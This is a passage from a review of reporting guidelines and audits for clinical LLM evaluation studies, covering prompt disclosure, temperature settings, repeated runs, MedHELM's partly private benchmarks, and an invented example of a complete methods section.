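The difference over prompt text matters most to anyone who wants to repeat a study. TRIPOD-LLM has items on how authors designed and selected their prompts and on what data they used for this, but a paper could satisfy both without printing any prompts. MI-CLEAR-LLM specifies prompt text that readers can copy and run. Park and colleagues justify this with a radiology study in which "Calculate the LI-RADS category" and "Determine the LI-RADS category" led to substantially different outputs (LI-RADS is a system for classifying liver lesions on scans).

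CHART's item on temperature applies to new, tuned and fine-tuned models, but its explanation counts a changed temperature as tuning. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 should therefore report it, while the item does not apply to one who keeps the default.

MI-CLEAR-LLM has the most detail on repeated runs, but one of its examples of good reporting repeats the misunderstanding about temperature 0. It quotes a study that set the temperature of the model Vicuna to 0, "thus removing the randomness", which would not be true on a shared server.

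Authors can satisfy a reporting checklist without doing what its items cover. CHART has an item for any evaluation of reproducibility, and the invented example of how to complete it reads "We did not assess the reproducibility of responses." Authors can likewise satisfy TRIPOD-LLM's items on data and code by explaining that neither is available.

All three guidelines warn that wording affects a model's output, and Gallifant and colleagues add that differences in prompting can skew comparisons between models. But none requires authors to show whether the ranking of models changes with the wording. MI-CLEAR-LLM comes closest. It asks for interim versions of prompts but not for the scores they produced. A small table would fill this gap. For five models and four templates, 20 scores would show whether the same model leads with every template.

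### How far studies comply

Three audits of clinical studies looked for similar items. The oldest, *Exploring Reproducibility Issues Related to the Use of Large Language Models* (Hanauer, Chen and Zheng), covers papers that PubMed listed in the year to February 2024. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of tumour boards, the meetings in which specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* examines radiology studies, and the previous section cited it on where those studies got their test cases.

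| Audit | Studies | Model version | Prompts | Settings | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanauer and colleagues | 173 | 42% gave neither version nor date | 80% gave them at least in part | 14% of the 96 GPT-4 studies | – |
| Radiology | 246 | 28% gave the exact version | 41% in full, 33% in part | 17% gave any | 23% gave the number of attempts |
| Tumour boards | 31 | – | 74% gave enough detail (23 studies) | 10% gave all (3 studies) | 29% tested consistency (9 studies) |

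The tumour-board studies seem to report their prompts much more often than the radiology studies, but they were judged by a looser standard. Konzmann and colleagues accepted either the exact prompt or enough detail to replicate it, while the radiology audit counted full prompts separately. The audits agree more closely on settings, which authors mostly leave out. The radiology paper gives the number of studies that reported settings as 41 in its table and 34 in its text, both below a fifth of the total.

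The lack of information about repeated runs is a serious problem because consistency varies so much between studies. Konzmann and colleagues cite one study of 362 breast cancer patients in which only 32% of ChatGPT's answers were fully consistent when the researchers repeated the same query. In another study, on head and neck cancer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time. Readers of the other 22 tumour-board studies cannot tell how consistent the tested model was.

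In radiology, the share of studies that reported full prompts fell from 51.6% to 30.3% after TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online in July 2024. The guideline is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the later group includes only papers published by the end of that year, and their authors had probably finished most of the work before they could have read it. The share that reported prompts in part rose from 26% to 40%, so some authors may have printed an example where earlier ones printed everything. Almost all the studies in the three audits predate CHART and the updated MI-CLEAR-LLM, so the figures cannot show whether those guidelines work.

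### MedHELM as a partly reproducible benchmark

Even with complete reporting, other teams cannot repeat an evaluation if they cannot obtain the cases. Sayed and Schuldt (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, classify MedHELM's 35 benchmarks as 14 public, 7 gated (researchers must apply for access) and 14 private. The private ones contain proprietary or restricted data that only the organisations holding them can use. MedHELM has open documentation to help others reproduce the leaderboard, but the Stanford team chooses which models to test and does not accept public submissions.

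Every benchmark has the same weight in the macro-average, so an outside team can recompute 40% of a model's overall score from the public benchmarks, and 60% if it gains access to all the gated ones. That is not enough to confirm a close ranking, such as o3-mini's lead of 0.02 over DeepSeek R1. If the two models tied on the 21 benchmarks the team could obtain, o3-mini would need an average lead of only 0.05 on the 14 private benchmarks to produce the published gap, and the team could not check whether it had one.

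If evaluators published the grade for every private case, with an arbitrary case number and without the patient's text, outsiders could recalculate the averages and test the differences between models, but they could not judge whether the grades were right. To check the grades, the hospitals that hold the data would have to let an independent team run the evaluation on hospital computers.

### A methods sentence, rewritten

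Here is an invented sentence of the kind that the audits found:

> We asked Model A and Model B 300 MedMCQA questions with a standard prompt at temperature 0, and Model A was more accurate (91% against 89%).

It leaves out the wording, the choice of questions, the versions, the dates, the number of runs and the treatment of unusable replies. A complete entry for the same invented study could read as follows:

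> *Cases.* We started with the 4,183 development questions of MedMCQA and removed 57 that refer to a missing picture. From the remaining 4,126, in their original order, we drew 300 with Python 3.12's random.sample function and seed 417. Supplementary file 1 lists the identifiers of the sampled and removed questions. *Templates.* Template 1 was "Choose the best answer to the question below. End with a line that gives only the letter of your answer." Template 2 was "A colleague needs help with this exam question. Pick the correct option, and put its letter alone on the last line." The question and its four options, labelled A to D, followed each template. A physician and a pharmacist wrote both templates and tried them on 40 other questions. They removed a sample answer from template 2 before the test and changed nothing afterwards. *Models.* We used Model A, version 2026-09-14, and Model B,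 whose developer publishes no version numbers and does not guarantee a stable version. We sent every prompt through the developers' APIs from Geneva between 9 and 11 November 2026. Each question was a new conversation, with no system prompt and with search switched off. *Settings.* The temperature was 0 for Model A. That setting is unavailable for Model B, so we used its default. Both models ran at their default reasoning level with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which no reply reached. We sent each prompt three times, 3,600 requests in all, and averaged the three grades. *Grading.* A script compared the letter on the last line with the official answer. We used no model judge. Refusals and replies without a letter counted as wrong (4 of Model A's 1,800 replies and 11 of Model B's). *Results.* With template 1, Model A scored 91.3% and Model B 89.3%, a gap (A minus B) of 2.0 points (95% interval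 −1.4 to 5.4). With template 2, Model A scored 90.0% and Model B 90.7%, a gap of −0.7 points (−4.0 to 2.6). The order of the models depends on the template, and neither gap is statistically significant. Supplementary file 2 contains our scripts and, for every request, the question identifier, model, template, run, full reply, extracted letter and grade.

The longer entry drops the original claim that Model A was more accurate, which depended on reporting only one template and no interval. Another team could rerun Model A while its developer still offers that version. A new run of Model B might test a different model, but anyone could still use the 1,800 stored replies to check the reported scores.
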